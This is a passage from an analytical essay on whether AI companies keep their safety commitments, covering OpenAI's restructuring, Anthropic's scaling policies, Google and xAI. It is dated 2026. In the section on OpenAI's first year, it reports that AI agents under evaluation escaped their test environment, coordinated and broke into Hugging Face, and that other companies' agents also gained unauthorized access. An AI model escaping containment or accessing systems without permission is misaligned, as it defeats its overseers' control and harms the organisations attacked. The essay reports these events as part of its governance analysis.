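- The committee's chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not sit on that board. Within a year, at least one more director must serve only the foundation.
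- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the state can hire experts at the foundation's expense to review major transactions.

The rule on safety decisions is stricter than the balancing duty in Delaware's law on public benefit corporations. The memorandum is also enforceable in a San Francisco court, which hears any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Under a standard clause, the parties have no other understandings on the subject, "oral or otherwise", so the state, at least, can no longer rely on unwritten expectations about the restructuring.

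The weaknesses of this structure lie in who makes the decisions. The foundation's board can choose to give up its Class N stock. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", and almost all of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board.

The foundation's wealth is a further problem because it gives the directors a reason not to halt a release. If a halt cut the value of a $500 billion company by 5%, the foundation's stake would lose $6.5 billion, which the directors could not have kept for themselves but could have spent on curing diseases. The three outside directors of 2023 did not face this trade-off, because the nonprofit's holding was not then comparable to a quarter of an ordinary company.

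Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". The attorneys general's involvement in the restructuring came closer to obtaining the public's consent than any other step in the company's history. OpenAI's first plan would have counted as erosion, because it removed the nonprofit's oversight and the attorneys general resisted it. The final version is an agreed revision to the extent that two state officials can speak for everyone, but Musk and many former employees never accepted it. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the plan, called the result contrary to the charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

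### The word "safely"

In its tax filing for 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, it dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and described the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a website that critics of the company published a year after the restructuring, treats the shorter mission statement on OpenAI's tax form as the removal of safety from the mission. *Not For Private Gain*, which is also critical of the company, found that the mission had not changed since the restructuring. The conclusion depends on which document one reads. The shorter wording had been in the Charter since 2018, and the attorneys general preserved the mission in the certificate of incorporation, not the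 one on the tax form. Delaware's summary of that mission still includes "safe development and distribution".

The legal effect is therefore probably slight. OpenAI (2026) uses the shorter wording in its public policy agenda and then lists safety first among its priorities. But the company consulted no one about the change, which its donors would have wanted to know about. The removed phrase about financial return had also described the original bargain more precisely than the adverb did.

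### What the Musk trial showed

Musk sued for up to $150 billion, which would have gone to charity, and asked the court to undo the for-profit structure. His case depended on showing that he and the other founders had agreed on something definite enough to enforce.

Some of the evidence supports Musk. Under the plan in the 2015 email, a foundation would own the technology. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop his donations unless the others committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about that structure. Two months later Brockman wrote in his private journal that if they made the commitment and converted three months afterward, "it was a lie".

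Other evidence points the other way. A month before the launch, Musk himself suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit might work better. In 2017, by OpenAI's account, he sought a majority stake and the chief executive's job in a for-profit version. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had always known the nonprofit form might not last, and that he sued because he could not have control. According to AP, Altman testified that the founders did not want artificial general intelligence "under the control of any one person".

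The documents show that the founders shared an understanding of what the laboratory was for but had not settled whether a business could own its work. In Gibbons's terms, the promise may have been credible in 2015, but it was not clear, and each founder could later remember the version that suited him. Brockman's note is harder to explain by this lack of clarity, since it shows at least one founder worrying that the others were about to give an assurance they might not keep.

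The court never weighed this evidence, because the advisory jury found unanimously in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The judge dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, along with his claim that Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but the judge thought the finding on timing was well supported and said she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Because the verdict concerned only timing, it is not evidence that OpenAI kept its founding commitments.

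### The first year under the new terms

The trial also produced the best evidence that the foundation uses its power. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said the company had not resisted.

The arrangement faced a much harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was evaluating had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Not For Private Gain (2026) reconstructed the warnings in a critical review that September. On June 27 OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 agents crashed an internal server, and three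 days later the company resumed its tests. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on those evaluations.

The committee is best known for its power to halt releases, and this harm came from models that OpenAI had not released. The terms also give the committee oversight of development, but its members are part-time directors who can veto only what they hear about. By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone had told them about the earlier escapes, and the foundation had no publicly known staff for overseeing the corporation.

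Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the commitments. It rated five as met and eight as presumably met, because nothing public suggested otherwise. It rated none as clearly broken but three as potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the foundation enough resources, and the independent majority on the corporation's board. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The coalition has an interest in finding fault, so the absence of any clear violation is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, though the "presumably met" ratings mostly reflect a lack of information.

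The review's most telling finding is that OpenAI left its stronger safety promises out of the rules it can be penalized for breaking. Those promises are in its Preparedness Framework, a voluntary policy that commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability in certain fields. The policy also covers models used only inside the company. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California and European rules. The company can face penalties in California for breaking this framework, which omits the commitment to stop and mostly covers models released to others. The older policy still applies, so OpenAI has not withdrawn its stronger promises. A cautious lawyer would advise the same approach, but anyone relying on those promises should know that breaking them carries no fine.

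OpenAI was also slow to update the older policy. It had promised to do so before any model reached a critical level, but it rated Astra, a model it had not yet released, critical for cyberattacks without having written the safeguards. On August 18 it announced that it would add them and slow its training in the meantime. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run.

One criticism no longer applied after September 9, when the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had once worked at OpenAI, to its own board but not the company's. The appointment met the requirement for a second separate director about six weeks early, and left nine of the foundation's eleven directors on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card* also lists directors' and executives' outside interests, including shares that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held in Cerebras, a chipmaker with a $20 billion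 OpenAI contract.

### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that three employees had left OpenAI. The company said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three, safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their own account in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups.

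Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had worked with other companies on making sure AI systems can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but gave no further details.

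Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers trying to hold a company to its commitments may share more than its rules allow, and every AI laboratory has secrets worth protecting. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the three disclosed. But the effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on who is right. If they become more careful about what they tell evaluators, fewer broken commitments will come to light, and the company will lose less by breaking them.

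The letter also urged OpenAI to honor its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that four organizations, including METR, were starting such work. So the company did not abandon that commitment, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

That same day, California sued the foundation and the corporation over the Hugging Face attack. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of providing little beyond public information in response to subpoenas. A year earlier, OpenAI had agreed to give the department timely information about its operations.

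The suit cites California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which apply to any business. These laws may be easier to use than the 2025 terms, because it would be very hard to prove that directors considered money when they should have considered only the mission. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, an OpenAI spokesperson complained that the suit seemed to target one company for a problem that all the major laboratories had found. The complaint is fair as a point about the technology, since agents from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI saw warnings and carried on.

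### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI argues that its mission required more capital than a charity could raise, and that the nonprofit still controls the business. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the nonprofit form had made it hard to raise money and to pay staff in shares. He also expected the safety committee to play a "pretty active role". By September 2026 the foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, more than it could plausibly have received in donations, and the foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

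OpenAI's need for capital is a persuasive reason for its 2019 restructuring, since the alternative was probably to fall behind. It is a weaker reason for the 2025 restructuring, because OpenAI had by then raised tens of billions of dollars under the old structure, though it was unclear whether it could continue on terms that investors liked less. The need for capital also does not justify threatening the shares of departing critics or promising a research team computing power that it never got.

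The nonprofit still controls OpenAI in law, and two delayed models suggest that it has some control in practice. But nobody has reported that either delay did the company much harm. The foundation has not yet blocked something that staff and investors badly want, as the board tried to do in 2023. The company is now worth about ten times what it was then, and it has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Directors who halted a major release would also reduce their own foundation's wealth, and they would still need the staff to stay.

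## Safety pledges at Anthropic, Google and xAI

OpenAI's commitments changed along with its legal form. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021, so changes in its commitments appear instead in its safety policy and in what people remember its leaders saying.

### What early supporters heard

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Anthropic's first investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave him the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post. This meant Anthropic would not release a model clearly better than anything its rivals had made public. After a conversation with Amodei in October 2022, the writer Gwern similarly understood that Anthropic would build the strongest models it could for safety research, but release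 only second-best ones and wait for others to move first.

In 2022, Anthropic employees told Ruben Bloom, who works on the forum LessWrong, that the company "commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less about their working there. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects Bloom's account and many others. But one researcher who was considering a job at Anthropic heard no such promise. The researcher understood that the company would think carefully about when to release models and would advance capabilities for the sake of safety research.

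After Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, someone asked the company about its release policy. In a LessWrong discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, that person reported that Anthropic said it had no policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art, and that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond it.

Several things could explain why these accounts differ. Anthropic always meant to build frontier models for research, so any promise can only have concerned releases, and the word "meaningfully" left room to argue about each release. The conversations were private, so nobody had to reconcile the different versions. Holding a model back also sacrificed little revenue in 2022, when there was hardly a market for chatbots. A plan and a promise are hard to tell apart when there is little to lose by following them, and Amodei may have been describing a plan when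 his listeners heard a promise. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, holding a model back meant giving up customers.

Anthropic benefited from the stronger version of the pledge. Drake Thomas, who works there, thinks that talk of not pushing the frontier did more to attract safety-minded staff than the company's written policy. Nobody has produced a written commitment that Anthropic breached. But several people came away with the same understanding, and the company apparently let it lapse without telling them, which is erosion even if Amodei never meant to bind the company.

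### A written promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. ASL-3 came to cover models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, and it required better filters and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

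Anthropic staff described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a real constraint. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, argued for such policies in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. When a critic complained that Anthropic's version didn't make clear when the company would pause, he replied that the critic evidently hadn't read it. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the original version as a "public commitment" not to train or release a potentially catastrophic model without adequate safeguards.

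The policy also had an exception for the behavior of rivals, and later versions broadened that exception. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the changes in wording.

| Version | Approximate value of Anthropic | Pledge to pause | When rivals' behavior could excuse Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | $4 billion | Yes | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a catastrophe |
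| 2.0, October 2024 | $18 billion | Yes | A rival passes a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | $380 billion | No | No excuse needed, because the costliest safeguards are now recommendations to the whole industry |

By its second version, the policy let Anthropic drop its pledge if even one competitor was careless. The company could also legally rewrite the policy at any time. Version 3.0 therefore removed a promise that was already conditional, although few people outside the company seem to have seen it as conditional.

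### Anthropic's reasons for dropping it

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons. First, its danger thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a large laboratory trial did not establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the requirements at the higher levels. The research organization RAND says that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

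In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also argues that the old policy made it harder to assess models honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the policy would have required it to stop or slow down, potentially for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The entrepreneurs in Hart's venture capital contracts faced a similar temptation.

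Karnofsky also says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Keeping the pledge required no sacrifice when Anthropic made it in 2023, but by 2026 the company could foresee having to make one. He considered the change urgent partly because abandoning the pledge at the last moment would have looked worse.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. It added a public roadmap of safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and Risk Reports every three to six months, which also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. It also promised to try to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. But it reduced protection against theft by state hackers to a recommendation to the industry, and it no longer commits to making an "affirmative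 case" that it has controlled the risks once AI can do the job of an entry-level researcher.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but warmed to it. They think Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, invoked its exception and played down the added risk, or admitted that it wasn't going to pause, and they prefer the admission. They also point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

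### Whether it broke its word

Many of the critics agree that the old policy was unworkable. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says Anthropic should never have published it and was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers.

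Thomas, an Anthropic employee, concedes much of this. He says that Anthropic's early text and many of its employees made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". He includes himself among those at fault. His admission is better evidence than the company's account or its critics', because an employee has little to gain from making it.

The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Anthropic used the policy's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit, and promote voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas accepts that the policy helped with recruitment but doubts that it weakened regulation, since such policies were meant to show lawmakers what they could require. California, New York and the European Union have since made developers publish safety frameworks, but none of the three requires a developer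 to pause the way the old policy did.

Staff had more chance to object to the change than outsiders did. They could follow early discussion of a policy like the new one from January 2025, and more of them saw drafts for about three months before its release. Seeing drafts did not amount to being asked for consent, but it let staff object or leave before the policy took effect. Outsiders who had defended the company, and anyone who had backed it because of the pledge, learned of the change when Anthropic announced it. For them the pledge eroded, even if Anthropic had good reasons for the change. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between February and July 2026, compared with four in the previous two and a half years.

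The broadest criticism came on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety organized, declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it calls dangerous, and of using "safety branding" to court investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". *AISN #86* reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Oliver Hart, whose work on control and incomplete contracts bears on this subject, also signed.

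"Quietly" fairly describes how Anthropic dropped its restraint about the frontier, but not how it released version 3.0, which it announced with a public explanation of what had gone wrong. The signatories also want different things. They include Nate Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed AI up. The list therefore shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not what they want it to do.

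The statement did no visible financial damage. Anthropic sold its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and the price rose by about a sixth on the first day. Investors did not penalize the company for weakening its pledges. Staff might, but they now hold publicly traded shares, which may give them a financial reason not to.

### Costs that Anthropic accepted

In the same month that it dropped the pledge to pause, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use Claude without limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had a two-year, $200 million agreement with the department, according to an earlier statement by Amodei. That is an average of $100 million a year, or about 1% of the company's annual revenue at the time, based on the figure of roughly $10 billion in Dubach's profile of the company.

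The department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can also drive away customers who work for the military. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic could not have known in February how serious the consequences of its refusal would be, but it did not back down as they grew worse.

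In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg credit Anthropic's structure for its standoff with the Pentagon. They argue that OpenAI can present a military contract as income for its charitable foundation, whereas Anthropic has no such charity and must justify the contract as safe AI development. This structure may have helped, but it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause in February 2026.

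The form of the two commitments is a better explanation. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic faced a specific demand and could refuse it that day. The pledge to pause concerned a future model, a threshold nobody could measure well, and a pause of unknown length. Mowshowitz concludes that a laboratory's stand on a present question deserves more trust than its promise to take one later. Refusing the Pentagon also had benefits. It showed staff and customers that the company would give something up, and investors valued Anthropic about four times as highly in November as in February.

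*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a longer defense of the company's record in which Amodei cites the clash. He was answering the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whose list of failings included the new scaling policy and a leaked draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei's examples in the company's favor include its support for California's safety law, strict filters on biological questions, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these had substantial costs, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several cases.

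On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay, and nothing obliges its rivals to wait.

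This estimate supports Karnofsky's view that one company can't improve safety much by stopping alone. But it also suggests that the delay may not set Anthropic back much in the race, so the delay is weak evidence that the company would accept a long one. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Six weeks is probably too short to meet that condition.

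### Google, DeepMind and weapons

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million. DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board and a promise that Google would keep their technology out of military and surveillance work. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, says co-founder Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers to get the board. Yudkowsky can recall no other case of someone in AI keeping an expensive promise about safety, and he says Google then broke its side of the deal.

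Google never disclosed who sat on the board. For years DeepMind's leaders asked for a separate legal structure, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's founders had given up the residual control rights when they sold the company, so they could not force Google to grant independence. They also depended on their owner's money. DeepMind's 2019 accounts show that its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of its debt.

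Google made a more specific promise in 2018. About 4,000 employees had protested Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it removed the list. Hassabis, by then head of all Google's main AI research, co-wrote the explanation, citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead.

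Google was worth roughly $800 billion when it made this promise and about three times as much when it withdrew the promise. Its staff lost influence over the same period. The 2018 protest ended a contract, but in April 2024 Google fired dozens of employees who had taken part in sit-ins over its cloud contract with the Israeli government. In the model's terms, Google had less to lose from disappointing its employees and more to gain from military customers.

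### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a public benefit corporation. State records show that it had given up that status by May 9, 2024. Later that month it announced a $6 billion investment that valued it at $24 billion. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its nonprofit mission. xAI did not announce that it had given up its public benefit status, and this became widely known only when CNBC reported it in August 2025.

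The status barely constrained xAI, because only shareholders can enforce its duties and Musk controlled the company. Giving it up also did xAI little harm, since few people had joined or funded the company because of its legal form. A company is no more likely to keep an undemanding promise than a demanding one if nobody will react when the promise is dropped.

xAI's safety framework had a similar history. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, report that xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. An earlier draft of the framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded those for hacking, and the final version, published in August, left the thresholds out. A draft binds nobody,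 but the timing makes it hard to believe that xAI removed them only because it had learned something about thresholds.

### Scores across the industry

Case histories tend to cover dramatic failures, so studies that grade many companies by the same criteria are a useful check. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight commitments they made to the Biden administration from 2023 on. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model. The average for that commitment was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

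The study gives companies credit only for what they disclose. A company with excellent security would score zero if it disclosed nothing, and companies have good reasons to keep security details private. The low average therefore reflects both broken promises and unreported work. Outsiders can't tell the two apart, so a promise loses most of its power to restrain the company that made it.

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them, and each of these four areas has equal weight. For each criterion, one researcher gave a score from 0% to 100%, and two others reviewed it.

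| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, Nvidia | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

A company that copied the best provision any company had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Much of what the typical company lacks is therefore feasible. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development.

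These scores measure only what a company has written down, so a firm could score well and then ignore its own framework. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped G42 write the framework they ranked third. Their highest score went to a version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pledge to pause and that no longer applies.

### Vague pledges and expensive ones

Stelling and colleagues deliberately mark down vague wording, so their scores can't show whether companies are more likely to break vague promises. The individual cases are a better guide to that question.

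| Pledge | Wording | Cost of keeping it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, not advancing the frontier | Unwritten | High after 2022 | Lapsed without an announcement |
| Anthropic, pausing if safeguards fall behind | Clear about pausing, vague about when | Possibly years of progress | Withdrawn before it applied |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 safeguards | Detailed | Moderate | Kept since May 2025 |
| Anthropic, limits on military use | Clear | A contract, then a government blacklisting | Kept so far |
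| Google, independent oversight of DeepMind | Vague | Some of Google's control | Never took effect |
| Google, no weapons | Fairly clear | Rising with military demand | Withdrawn after seven years |
| xAI, public benefit status | Vague duties in a clear legal form | Very low | Given up within fourteen months |
| xAI, sharing test results | Clear | Low | Missed for Grok 4 |

At Anthropic, demanding pledges held up worse than moderate ones, except for the limits on military use. This is the fairest comparison because the company and its leaders stayed the same. The pattern is weaker across companies, since xAI dropped two of the least demanding commitments on the list, neither of which its supporters had asked for.

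The vagueness of a pledge seems to affect how it ends more than whether it ends. Google had promised in fairly plain words not to build weapons, so it had to delete the promise publicly and explain why. Anthropic could move past its informal understanding about the frontier without deleting anything. OpenAI's Charter is still in place, and its wording is loose enough to allow a military contract. Eight cases are too few to settle the question, especially since breaches of clear pledges are much easier to notice.

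### Company value, competition and learning

A company's value alone does not explain whether it keeps its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause but kept its limits on military use. Its value had grown almost a hundredfold since it wrote the pledge. xAI gave up its legal status while it was worth a small fraction of what Anthropic or Google was. The industry scores show no simple pattern either. The largest companies on the list, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta, average just under 19%, almost exactly the median. This fits the theory, in which a bigger company is more likely to break its commitments only if temptation grows faster than the value of its relationships.

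Competition is a better-supported explanation. Google gave it as a reason in 2025, and so did Anthropic in 2026, when an executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The successive exceptions in Anthropic's policy all concern what rivals do. Karnofsky believes that if a leading company paused, some companies close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity.

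Competition is also the easiest excuse, since every company has rivals. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic was arguably in the lead when it withdrew its pledge, and a leader can wait more safely than a company that is behind. The Pentagon case doesn't fit this explanation well either, because Anthropic refused even though OpenAI was ready to take the contract. Competition seems to make companies drop commitments that would take them out of the race, but they can still keep ones that would only lose them a customer.

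Learning is a serious explanation for Anthropic's change, because the company has described in detail what it got wrong about measuring danger. But it also learned that rivals would not follow and governments would not act, so this explanation overlaps with competition. xAI did not cite any lesson for its change of status, and Google explained its change by describing the state of the world and said little about weapons.

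Version 3.0 tightened Anthropic's duties to report, explain itself and plan, none of which stops it from training or selling a model, and loosened the duties that could have. Karnofsky openly defends this pattern because he wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain". That is a reasonable rule for choosing policies, but it means that the commitments most likely to be dropped are the ones that would restrain the company when the stakes are highest. According to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*, Chris Painter of METR fears a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment forces a decision. The best evidence that Anthropic is learning, and not just yielding to commercial pressure, would be a later version that adds a duty with a substantial financial cost.

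## Trusts and foundations that control companies

Anthropic's board can rewrite the company's safety policy, so the policy's strength depends on the directors' commitment to it. A trust with no stake in the profits has the right to elect most of the directors. Other companies have had broadly similar owners for decades, and their records help show what such an owner can protect.

### Votes without profit

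A trust like Anthropic's gets its power in four steps.

1. The company amends its certificate of incorporation to create a special class of stock, which carries the right to elect certain directors but no claim on profits.
2. It issues that stock to a trust, whose trustees must vote it as the trust's terms require.
3. The trustees elect directors and can remove them.
4. The directors appoint the chief executive and oversee the company's biggest decisions.

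Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on their second day of trading (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If delaying a model lowered the share price by 1%, each co-founder would lose about $213 million, or $43 million after giving away 80% of their shares, as all seven have pledged to do. The trustees would lose nothing, so their financial temptation to break a commitment stays close to zero however much the company is worth.

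A trustee can still want Anthropic to win the race as sincerely as its founders do. Trustees also depend on the company for information, and they serve one-year terms that their colleagues decide whether to renew, so a trustee who wants to challenge the company needs allies among them. A trustee may also want a job at the company. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job affected his work as a trustee, but a ban on such moves would remove the doubt.

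Trustees with no financial stake in a company may still choose directors who have one. When Anthropic announced its trust in 2023, it pointed out that companies often pay directors in stock, which ties them to the shareholders' interests.

Many foundations, including OpenAI's, hold ordinary shares as well as votes, so they have less to give away when the company's value falls. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock, worth some $75 billion at that closing price, into a charitable fund separate from the trust. The trustees therefore don't have to weigh a safety delay against a possible loss of grant money.

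### The design of 2023

Anthropic justified the trust by pointing to externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company for terms that protect them, but the public can't. Anthropic expected ordinary corporate governance to serve the public less well as externalities grew, and it thought those of AI might be larger than any before. It intended the trust to deal with extreme events, not to intervene in everyday business. For example, the trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

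The trust was supposed to become more powerful as Anthropic grew and had more to gain from breaking its commitments. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped design the trust, explains that the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years. It reasoned that a young company works best with few people to consult, but needs more checks as it matures and affects society more.

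Trustees can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. It must also warn the trustees before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The warning doesn't give the trustees a veto, so they would have to stop the step through the directors they had elected.

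The enforcement terms are weaker. Beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who neglect them, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else must be able to enforce its purpose. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees became too timid, only the parties the trust exists to restrain could sue them. OpenAI's nonprofit at least answers to two attorneys general.

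### Slow appointments and changing trustees

An earlier version of the trust, written into Anthropic's 2021 investment documents, was due to elect its first director in 2023. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's seats, joined the board only in the spring of 2024. According to Zinner, the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors in February 2026. In April it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, who joined Kreps, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Kreps resigned in May, and as of October 7 the trust had not replaced him, according to loops.

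The vacancy shifted power from the trust to the chief executive, because Anthropic's charter at the time let the chief executive break ties. With one seat empty, the board had three trust directors and three others, so Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in a deadlock. The trust had waited years for a majority on the board and held one for about a month. The vacancy may have an innocent explanation. loops presumes that Kreps left over a conflict of interest, and few people qualified to oversee an AI company have no ties to the industry.

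The trustees themselves have almost all changed. Anthropic's board chose the first five in 2023 after a year-long search:

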